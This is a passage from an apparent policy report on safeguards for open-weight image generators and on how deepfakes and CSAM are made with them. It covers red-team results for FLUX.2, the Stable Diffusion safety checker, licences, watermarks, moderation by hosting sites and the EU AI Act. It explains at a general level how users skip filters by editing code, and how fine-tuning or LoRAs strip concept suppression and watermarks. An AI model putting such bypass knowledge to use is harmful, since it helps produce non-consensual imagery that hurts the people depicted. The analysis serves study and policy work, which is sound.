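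Those earlier versions had presumably already been trained on filtered data, so the figures measure the further reduction from fine-tuning. They also suggest that filtering had left a good deal for fine-tuning to remove, which is consistent with the experiments on filtered models. But the company gives no absolute rates. A 77% reduction would leave 9.2% of attacks successful if 40% had worked before, and 0.9% if 4% had.

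At Black Forest Labs' request, Cinder ran the same tests on other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. The published chart shows each model's rate only relative to that of the worst, HunyuanImage 3.0, so readers can rank the models but can't tell how often any of them failed.

The comparison probably favours FLUX.2 somewhat, because Cinder also tested the model's early and intermediate versions, and Black Forest Labs used the results to improve its safeguards. The other developers had no such chance to prepare for these kinds of attack. Still, preparation alone can't easily explain a more than tenfold difference, which suggests that competitors could do considerably more before release.

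The tests did not measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRA files. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and says it expects users to find its safeguards harder to circumvent than those of other models, but it offers no measurements to support this. It could get some legally by suppressing a lawful concept in the same way and measuring how quickly fine-tuning restores it. Creţu and colleagues used such a substitute, the child wearing glasses, in their experiments.

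## Filters and licence terms supplied with the weights

Some developers supply a filter with their weights, and some publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain images. Black Forest Labs does both for most versions of FLUX.2, in addition to its safety training. These measures resemble the checks and terms of a hosted service, but they depend much more on the person who runs the model.

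### How a hosted service checks requests

Stability AI releases weights and also runs a hosted service, which applies a text filter to each prompt. If the user uploads a picture, the service compares its hash with Thorn's list of hashes of known CSAM and runs a classifier for sexual content. It refuses any request that fails a check. OpenAI also examines the prompt and the uploaded picture together, because an instruction that is harmless for one photograph can be abusive for another.

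Other protections depend on records and accounts. Stability AI's moderators review flagged prompts and images, along with a sample of unflagged ones, which can reveal what the filters miss. They can warn users or close their accounts, and users can appeal. Businesses that build products on the service can attach an identifier to each request to trace misuse to a particular customer. In the year to April 2025, the company sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

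The checks matter more for some subjects than for others. In OpenAI's test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the checks blocked most of the prompts for sexual content but only 16.3% of those for violence or gore. Even so, only 0.64% of the violent prompts led to a violating image that got past the checks, because the model usually produced a safe image instead. Without any checks, up to about 90% of the sexual prompts might have succeeded, compared with about 17% of the violent ones.

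A developer can supply the prompt and image checks as software alongside the weights, but not the moderators, the logs or the threat of losing an account. On a home computer nobody else sees a blocked attempt, so a user can try again until an image passes, or remove the filter.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-studied filter of this kind is Stable Diffusion's safety checker. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the developers added it to the code three days before the model's public release in August 2022.

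The checker works on finished images. CLIP's image encoder turns each image *x* into an embedding *e(x)*, and the checker compares it with 17 fixed embeddings, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>17</sub>, each of which represents a forbidden concept. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a picture of a naked person should be close to the embedding of a word such as "nudity". The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

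$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Each concept has its own threshold, *t<sub>i</sub>*. The checker rejects the image if, for at least one concept,

$$\cos(e(x),c_i) - t_i + a > 0$$

The adjustment *a* is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if the image is close enough to any of three further "special care" concepts. Suppose a concept's threshold is 0.200 and an image's similarity to it is 0.195. The image normally passes, but if it is also close enough to a special care concept, the sum is 0.005 and the checker rejects it. The program then blacks out the whole image and suggests trying another prompt.

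According to a code comment cited by Boykis (2022) in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, a higher adjustment makes the filter stricter but blocks more harmless images. A developer who uses the filter thus faces the same trade-off as one who filters a dataset, and sets it by changing one number.

#### What it covered

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues computed embeddings for a long list of candidates and looked for matches, recovering 15 exactly and coming very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children.

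The checker had no concept for violence or gore, and the researchers found that it didn't block violent or gory images, even ones showing children. A special care concept only made the checker slightly stricter about sexual content and never blocked an image by itself. This narrow scope probably helps explain why the checker missed most of the images that LlavaGuard flagged in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison.

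The checker also made mistakes on the subjects it did cover. It used one embedding to summarise the whole picture, so explicit content in only part of a scene may not bring the embedding close enough to a forbidden concept. In one of the researchers' tests, the checker let explicit images through about half the time. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Boykis tried to make a picture of dolphins and got a black square.

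The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to avoid exposing users to explicit language. The reason is understandable, but hiding them left people building applications unable to tell that they needed a separate filter for violence. The checker's documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, offers little help, since many of its entries read "More information needed".

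#### Why users could leave it out

The checker is separate from the generator and doesn't alter its weights. It runs after the image has been generated on the user's computer, and a step in the code then blanks any image it flags. Anyone who can edit the code can skip that step.

Some users never had the safety checker. Boykis notes that it came with Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, but not with the model that people could download and run separately. The standard package for Stable Diffusion 2.1 didn't include it either, as samulik noted in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Users who wanted the checker had to find out that it was missing and add it themselves.

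### Filters supplied with newer models

The model card Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* describes filters for sexual content and for material that infringes intellectual property. They check the model's inputs and outputs, so they can catch an unsuitable prompt or uploaded photograph before generation starts.

Black Forest Labs applies more filters on its own servers, and lists sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and self-harm among the subjects they cover. For an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, the firm Hive supplied the hosted filters for CSAM and NCII, and customers could not adjust or remove them, according to NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*. Customers could adjust the gore filter to suit their work. This distinction is sensible because gore has legitimate uses, such as in horror films, and CSAM has none. The developer can't impose this distinction on downloaded software.

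Black Forest Labs reports that further tests by Cinder, the firm that tested FLUX.2 before release, suggested that ordinary moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, but the company gives no figures. If the result holds, it helps websites that moderate their users' images, but it doesn't apply to people who run the model without a filter.

A company that hosts someone else's model can also add its own filter. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* lists the company's Cosmos guardrail software alongside one of the smaller FLUX.2 models.

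### Licences that restrict use

A developer can't force users to keep a filter, so it may make certain behaviour a condition of the licence. Open-source licences, by definition, don't restrict what people use the software for. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) do, and the OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely.

Stable Diffusion 1.x came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids, among other things, breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing or defaming people, spreading false information to harm others, and giving medical advice. It doesn't forbid violent images or sexual images of adults in general. The model card was stricter and, as quoted by Boykis, counted "egregious violence and gore" and impersonating people without their consent as misuse.

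The licence also covers derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions. Anyone who distributes one has to impose the same use restrictions on the recipients, who have to do the same if they pass it on. Klyman cites a legal scholar's argument that this chain is weak because people who pass on the model don't have to enforce the restrictions against their recipients, and the original developer can't sue those recipients.

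#### The FLUX.2 [dev] licence

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers the company's [dev] models and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. To try to avoid one of these problems, the company grants rights directly to every recipient. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the licence and, if they changed the model, say so.

The definition of a derivative includes any "customized or fine-tuned version" of the model and any "work based on" it. The second phrase seems broad enough to cover a LoRA file, which is useless without the original model. Someone could argue that a LoRA isn't a version of the model, because the file contains only a correction and none of the original weights.

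Unusually, the licence also requires users either to maintain filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or to make sure that images are reviewed for such content before anyone distributes or displays them. Users can choose the supplied filters or others. Companies that pay to use the model commercially have the same choice under Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*.

This duty is substantial for a website with thousands of customers, because reviewing every image by hand would be slow and expensive. It is much lighter for a person working alone, who can look at each picture and treat that as the review. A separate clause prohibits generating CSAM or NCII, even if the user reviews the images.

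A further clause prohibits users from removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model, or enabling functions that the model disables. It is unclear how this fits with the freedom to choose a different filter or use human review instead, and whether an artist who fine-tunes the model to draw lawful nudes has enabled a disabled function. This matters because any breach ends the licence automatically.

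#### FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and Apache 2.0

Black Forest Labs released its smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people use, modify and sell the model for any purpose. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, only encourages people to use filters. It also lists forbidden uses, including NCII, harassment and deceptive content, but states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Someone who ignores the list therefore doesn't breach the licence, though they may be committing a crime.

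The company says it approved this release based on its safety tests, in which the [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities of the FLUX.2 family. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the weights as released, but the tests did not measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRA training. The card recommends the 4B Base model for both, and the model runs on consumer hardware because it needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory.

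#### Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage

The licences of Chinese models vary just as much. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, and three later versions had the same licence. In September 2026, however, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 for non-commercial use only, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Modell-News*. A business that wants to use it has to request a separate licence by email.

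Tencent's 2025 licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 allows most businesses to use the model but includes an acceptable use policy. The licence doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission.

| Model | Licence | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] 9B | FLUX Non-Commercial License | No commercial use without a separate licence; filters or review required; unlawful content prohibited |
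| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Apache 2.0 | None on content |
| Qwen-Image | Apache 2.0 | None on content |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen Research License | No commercial use without a separate licence |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent Hunyuan Community License | Acceptable use policy; excluded regions; limit on large companies |

A strict licence doesn't mean that a model is safe. In Cinder's tests, HunyuanImage 3.0 was the most vulnerable model, while the FLUX.2 [klein] 4B models, whose licence doesn't restrict content, were among the most resistant. A ban on commercial use may also be meant more to protect revenue than to prevent harm.

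A licence change affects only new releases. Cornelißen expects many businesses to stay with the older, weaker Qwen-Image models because those models' licence still permits commercial use. Black Forest Labs also adopted a new licence, the "FLUX Kommunity License", for *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), but people can still use FLUX.2 [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0.

### Enforcing a licence

Black Forest Labs describes its licences as "enforceable". To enforce one against a person, the company would have to discover the breach, identify the person, link the images to its model, and persuade a court to grant a useful remedy.

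#### Discovering a breach and identifying the user

Black Forest Labs says it may contact known users of FLUX.2 [dev] at random to check that they have filters or reviewers. This could work for companies that offer the model openly, but it can't reach someone who makes images at home and tells no one.

To download FLUX.2 [klein] 9B from Black Forest Labs' Hugging Face page, people have to log in, share their contact details and accept the licence. This gives the company a long list of names, since the page recorded 223,253 downloads in a single month. The list is incomplete because the licence allows people to share copies. Another Hugging Face user has uploaded the model, and people who download such a copy don't have to give Black Forest Labs their details.

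Content policies are easier to enforce on hosted services. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to get round the safeguards on its hosted image generator. The group had to connect to Microsoft's servers to make images, which gave the company a way to investigate them. Someone who runs FLUX.2 on their own computer makes no such connection to Black Forest Labs.

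The FLUX licence is easier to enforce against a public website than against a private user. It doesn't count direct interaction with end users as non-commercial, even if the service is free. A "nudify" site that runs FLUX.2 [dev] without a commercial licence therefore breaches the licence. Black Forest Labs would have to prove only that the site uses the model, not that any image is unlawful.

#### Proving which model made an image

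An ordinary image file doesn't record which weights produced it, and several models can produce images of the same scene in a similar style. A fine-tuned model is even harder to identify, because fine-tuning can change its style.

A developer may be able to show that a LoRA file on a public website is for its model, even if it can't prove where a given image came from. The file's matrices have to match the size of the matrices they correct in the base model, and the uploader usually names that model so that others can use the file.

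#### The law and the available remedies

Licences for model weights usually rely on copyright, but Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. Unlike software, which people write, weights are calculated by a training program.

If copyright does apply, developers can cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a US appeals court held that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. A court can order an infringer to stop, even if the software was free and its owner lost no sales.

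If copyright doesn't apply, the developer can still argue that users who ignored terms they had accepted broke a contract. That argument is weaker against someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted the terms. The developer might also struggle to show a financial loss from one person's misuse of a free model.

A user who breaches the FLUX licence loses all rights to the model and must stop using it. The company can't delete the user's copy, so it would need a court order against anyone who refuses. The user must also cover the company's losses if somebody sues it over the user's images, but this promise has little value if the user has no money. The licence gives no rights to anyone else, so a woman whose former partner uses FLUX.2 to make fake nudes of her can't sue him under it and would have to rely on other laws.

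Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but the FLUX.2 documents don't give the number of requests or their results. Because a breach ends the licence automatically, a termination may also leave no public record. Court cases alone would therefore be a poor measure of how often developers enforce their licences.

Companies that offer a model to their own customers may be the easiest to hold to a licence. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025), for example, requires customers to accept additional terms before they can use the model on Invoke's servers. Invoke could lose its contract with Black Forest Labs, and it knows who its customers are. Klyman expects private companies to comply with use restrictions because breaking them carries legal risks, but he doubts that the restrictions do much to change how ordinary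 individuals behave.

### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is information attached to an image file that records where the image came from. Many companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The service that makes an image adds a statement of its origin and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. Metadata is easy to lose, though, because screenshots don't copy it and some websites delete it from uploads.

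A watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels, usually too faint to see, that special software can detect. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for ChatGPT Images 2.5.

Neither signing images nor watermarking them works well with open weights. A developer can't include its secret signing key with a download, because anyone could extract the key and sign other images with it. The FLUX.2 [dev] repository therefore only links to the C2PA standard, while the company's hosted service signs its images. The repository also includes example watermarking code, but it runs as a separate step that users can leave out, like the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Stability AI had no provenance marking in its openly released models as of April 2025, and reported that some watermarks reduced image quality.

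A more durable approach is to train the watermark into the model. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues fine-tuned the part of the autoencoder that turns latents into pixels to hide a signature in every image it produced. Their detector identified more than 90% of these images even after cropping removed nine-tenths of each one, and it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a million unmarked images. Users can't switch this watermark off with a setting, but *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) showed that further fine-tuning can remove it without reducing image quality. Users could also replace the autoencoder with an unmarked one.

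A watermark can help a developer trace an image to a model if the user hasn't tried to hide the image's origin. An image without a watermark may still have come from that model. A detected watermark may also be misleading if the code for adding it is public, because someone could add it to a real photograph to make it look fake. The watermark identifies the model, not the user, unless the developer gives each user a differently marked copy.

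### Whom vague terms deter

Critics can fairly object that vague licence terms mostly restrict people who were never likely to cause harm. The FLUX licence prohibits "abusive" activity and any use that is "likely to" violate someone's legal rights, including rights over their likeness. A magazine that wants to publish a satirical picture of a politician might have to ask lawyers in several countries whether those terms allow it. If the lawyers are unsure, the magazine may choose another model or drop the picture. Someone making CSAM already risks prison, so the threat of losing a software licence adds almost no deterrent.

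The licence may still deter people between these extremes. Klyman points out that most users aren't malicious and may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. A student tempted to make a fake nude of a classmate might reconsider after seeing it listed as a prohibited use. This would work only if the student reads the licence and the prohibition is specific, since "abusive activity" is easier to explain away as a joke.

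Defenders of broad licence terms also argue that the terms give the developer grounds to request takedowns. The developer can tell a hosting site that a LoRA file or an app breaches the model's licence, whereas it might otherwise have to persuade the site that the file or app is illegal in a particular country. Apache 2.0 gives the developer no such grounds, although a site can still remove a file under its own rules.

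This is a good argument for a licence with use restrictions, but a weaker one for making those restrictions vague. A ban on NCII gives a site a clear reason to remove a file advertised for undressing real people. The word "abusive" adds little there, and in less obvious cases the site has to decide what the developer meant. By naming the worst uses precisely, a developer could keep much of its power to request takedowns and give magazines and artists less reason to avoid the model.

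## Action by hosting sites and regulators after release

Most people who want a modified image generator download one from a hosting site, or run it there in a web browser, instead of training their own. The site's operator can remove a LoRA file or ban its uploader without first proving that anyone broke a licence. Regulators can also pressure developers, and since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited the release of some image generators that lack adequate safeguards.

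### How hosting sites moderate models

A site can check a model when somebody uploads it, or wait for a complaint. At upload, it can most easily check the name, description, tags and sample images. The file itself contains only numbers, and running every model to see what it produces would take a lot of computing power. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs in 2024, or about 1,200 a day (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*).

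Complaints are a poor way to find models made for non-consensual intimate imagery, although waiting for them takes hosting sites less work than searching for the models. Civitai and Hugging Face both let people report a model, but a woman can't report a model of herself unless she knows it exists.

Removing a model from one site doesn't delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can upload it to another site. The new site could compare the hashes of uploaded files with those of banned files, but this would miss a banned file that someone had saved in another format. Two LoRA files can also contain different matrices *A* and *B* whose product *BA* is the same, so they alter the model identically but have different hashes.

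### Deepfake models on Civitai

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly available models made to generate images of a particular real person. They used listings up to December 2024 and generated no images.

The 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai had 14.9 million downloads. Four in five were LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploaders tagged about 5,000 of the models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work).

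These figures don't show how many sexual images people made. Some users probably wanted fan art or parody, and a single download can lead to thousands of images or none. The count also leaves out untagged and privately shared models.

The researchers then labelled a smaller set of models by hand, using each model's name and description. The set covered variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people actually used.

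| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Made to depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Made to depict a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Many uploaders said they had needed only about 20 pictures of the person.

#### The gap between the rules and the listings

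Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context". In practice, this applied to images on the site, not to what a model could produce once downloaded. An uploader could therefore offer a model of an actress with a few harmless sample pictures and stay within the rules. According to one model's description on the site, the uploader had trained it on sexual images.

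Hugging Face had a stricter rule that covered what Civitai's rules missed. It banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined, so nearly 200 models on Hugging Face probably broke this rule, which the site failed to enforce.

Civitai did better at keeping out models designed to produce CSAM. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them, and the researchers found no models made for photorealistic pictures of children. Such models are easier to ban than models of adults because the site doesn't have to consider whether the person consented.

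Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and that they ban repeat offenders. Bans would have some effect, since one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, but the effect would be limited because half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

#### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that Civitai users then organised an archive of the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for almost five months despite several requests to remove them.

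The ban still seems to have made these models harder to find. About a seventh as many reappeared on Hugging Face as Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, although other copies may be on less public sites. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited the models, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found some that a simple search of file names would have caught, because the names openly described their sexual purpose.

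### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs models for people through "Spaces", small web applications that anyone can build and others can use in a browser. The site had 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026, when Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied how easily people could use them to make NCII. They carried out the study, *Unmoderated by Design*, for AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

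They first looked for safeguards by collecting the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and having a language model examine the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished images, typically with the old Stable Diffusion safety checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. This method would miss any check outside a Space's own code, such as filtering by a company that the Space sends its requests to.

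A missing filter matters less if the model can't produce nudity. The researchers tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, asking each in one plain sentence to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. The sample is small, but the test was easy to pass because the researchers didn't disguise the request.

To measure demand, the researchers published image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and always returned an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, concerned a minor. (A follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of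 NCII Capability*, says that up to 4.5% of requests targeted children. The earlier figure comes to about 4.9% of all requests, so the two nearly agree.)

The 73% figure could be too high, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. People who want to remove a background can use almost any image editor, but people whom ChatGPT has refused have to look elsewhere, so an unknown Space may attract an unusual share of them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts, so they can't tell how many people made the requests, and someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even so, within a week the Spaces received about 650 requests to sexualise someone in a picture, although they were new and never worked.

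AI Forensics gave Hugging Face the findings before publication. The report includes some of the company's feedback but no separate reply from it. Politicians reacted within days. France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). A US senator wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July to ask what review a tool went through before it became public (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

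### Whether developers' choices predict misuse

A hosting site can only remove models that someone has already made. Kamachee and colleagues argue that much of the harm starts earlier, with the developer. In their view, a developer foreseeably contributes to abuse if it trains a realistic video generator without filtering sexual content out of the training data, adds no safeguards after training, and releases the weights. Hosting sites that don't moderate make the problem worse.

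The researchers searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models for ten families of open-weight video generators. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means people use a model disproportionately for sexual content. Wan 2.x, from Alibaba, accounted for 40.1% of the sexual results on Reddit and 15.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.54. They also checked which safeguards the developers had reported.

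| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio among models on Civitai and the archive | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | One sentence on data filtering |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | NCII ban in the licence |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | NCII ban in the licence |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | None |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | Unspecified filtering and testing |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | Tests for sexual content; NCII ban in the licence |
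| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

These results only weakly support the claim about developers. Wan's developer was one of only two that mentioned filtering sexual content, yet people used Wan the most to make such content. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, but the model had some of the lowest ratios. Cosmos fits the argument better, but it is a model for training robots, so few people would choose it for pornography anyway. Quality and ease of use could explain much of the pattern. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclose too little for anyone to link particular safeguards to later harm. They also use sexual content in general as a proxy for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems.

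Their better evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, whose developer filtered sexual content strictly for version 2 but not for version 1. They suspect the developer relaxed the filter for the later SDXL. The first column below gives the number of sexual variants they found on Civitai, and the second is calculated from their published ratios.

| Family | Sexual variants | Other variants |
|---|---|---|
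| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | About 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | About 27,600 |

Version 2 had 199 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also had about 81 times fewer variants of other kinds. Most of the difference therefore arose because people avoided version 2 in general, and the share of variants that were sexual fell much less than their number. Users' complaints suggest that the filter caused some of that unpopularity. If so, filtering reduced misuse partly by making the model less appealing to users.

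Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's precautions can help even when people can switch to a less careful developer's model, because the extra effort deters casual users, many of whom are teenagers. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, since someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no legal substitute. But the finding is still a good reason for a site to remove models even when it can't remove every copy.

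Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee safety. xAI's hosted Grok produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour during a wave of misuse that began in late December 2025.

### The European Union's prohibition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive.

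#### Two routes to liability

Under the Act, a provider is the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A provider breaks the new rules if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates clearly has that purpose.

A provider with no such purpose can also be liable, if both of these conditions hold:

- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, "without requiring significant technical modification".
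- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct any misuse that people observe or report.

A general-purpose image generator can therefore stay on the market even if someone occasionally gets it to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). This approach resembles an Arkansas law, passed in April 2025, that lets the state's attorney general sue a developer whose image generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

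A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses a system, breaks the rules only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Generating such an image by accident doesn't break them.

#### What counts as a significant modification

For open-weight models, much depends on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Skipping the line of code that runs a safety filter is surely not a significant modification, while collecting thousands of images and training the model for weeks surely is. Most misuse of open-weight models falls between these, and often involves adding a LoRA that somebody else made.

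A regulator could judge how significant a modification is by how much work it takes the user. Downloading and adding a LoRA takes a few minutes, so on this reading the developer would have to expect it and guard against it. But earlier experiments found that no current safeguard reliably survives training on the content the developer removed. A regulator could instead look at how much the model has changed. A LoRA alters the weights and can add an ability that the original model lacked, so the person who made the LoRA would be responsible. This second reading would relieve developers of responsibility for much of the existing misuse.

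The recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that guide how an EU law is interpreted, don't settle this. Recital 12 says only that providers should consider foreseeable ways to bypass their safeguards "without significant technical modification".

#### What counts as reasonable and adequate

Under recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital lists measures a provider could use, most of which work less well once the weights are public.

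| Measure in recital 12 | What happens to it in an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning; refusal training | Remains in the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Safe prompt design and output controls; prompt guardrails; content classifiers and filters | Works only if whoever runs the model keeps it |
| Usage restrictions | Apply through the licence |
| Abuse detection | Needs a service that can see requests |
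| Notice and action (responding to reports) | Can remove a listing, but not downloaded copies |

The recital makes some allowance for this. When people bypass a safeguard, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, "such as open-source releases". A developer might therefore have to fix the next version and warn users, but not recall millions of copies. This allowance doesn't excuse a developer from taking precautions before release, so the law gives developers more reason to filter their data and suppress concepts in the weights.

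#### A precise image and imprecise safeguards

Recital 12 describes the prohibited image in detail, listing the intimate parts as genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The description covers a realistic body even in an absurd setting, but not a cartoonish or physically impossible one. Users may change the background of an existing nude but may not expose more of the body. The rule also makes allowances for medical uses and clothes-fitting apps. Unlike Minnesota's law, the EU rule has an exception for consent, and a system meant to make intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect that consent.

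The regulation describes safeguards with words such as "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "sufficiently". It sets no maximum failure rate, required test or minimum set of measures. In Kaplow's terms, the definition of the image is close to a rule, and the duty to prevent it is a standard.

This combination has advantages. People need to know which images are illegal, and the answer is unlikely to change much. A list of compulsory filters, though, would soon be out of date because the best safeguards change. But the developer of an open-weight model has to judge before release which safeguards are adequate, and "the state of the art" may improve afterwards. A regulator could treat FLUX.2's lead over its rivals in Black Forest Labs' tests as evidence of what is now possible, or decide that one company's results are not enough to define a standard.

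The European Commission's original guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before these prohibitions existed. The new regulation sets no deadline for guidance on them, though it does for several other subjects.

#### Who escapes the prohibition

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties but not from Article 5, so someone who gives away a system for making NCII is not exempt merely because it is free and open source. Weights released without software are harder to classify, because the Act generally treats them as a "model" and the prohibition applies to a "system". Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators meant to cover at least some of them.

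Article 5 may not cover hosting sites either, because "placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, which the uploader normally does. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, similarly objects that the EU is banning apps while the tools behind them sit on Hugging Face. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, can make a site liable if it learns of illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly. If an uploader broke Article 5, a complaint would therefore give the site a stronger legal reason to remove the upload than before.

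A person who makes fake nudes at home isn't a deployer under the EU AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use, so that conduct is left to criminal law. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to criminalise making sexually explicit fakes and then publishing them. Someone who keeps the images private isn't covered unless national law goes further.

#### Fines and enforcement

The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 5. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. The new regulation extends the lower limit to somewhat larger firms for other breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5.

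The EU's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. National authorities oversee most other systems, including those of small "nudify" sites that run someone else's open-weight model. These sites are numerous and can move abroad, so they may be harder to punish than the large companies.

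#### Arguments about the prohibition

The European Union's legislators argue that the restriction on free expression is narrowly tailored. It covers only realistic images of identifiable people, allows consensual ones, and requires only reasonable precautions from developers whose systems have other purposes. Unlike earlier laws against sharing NCII, it applies before anyone has become a victim.

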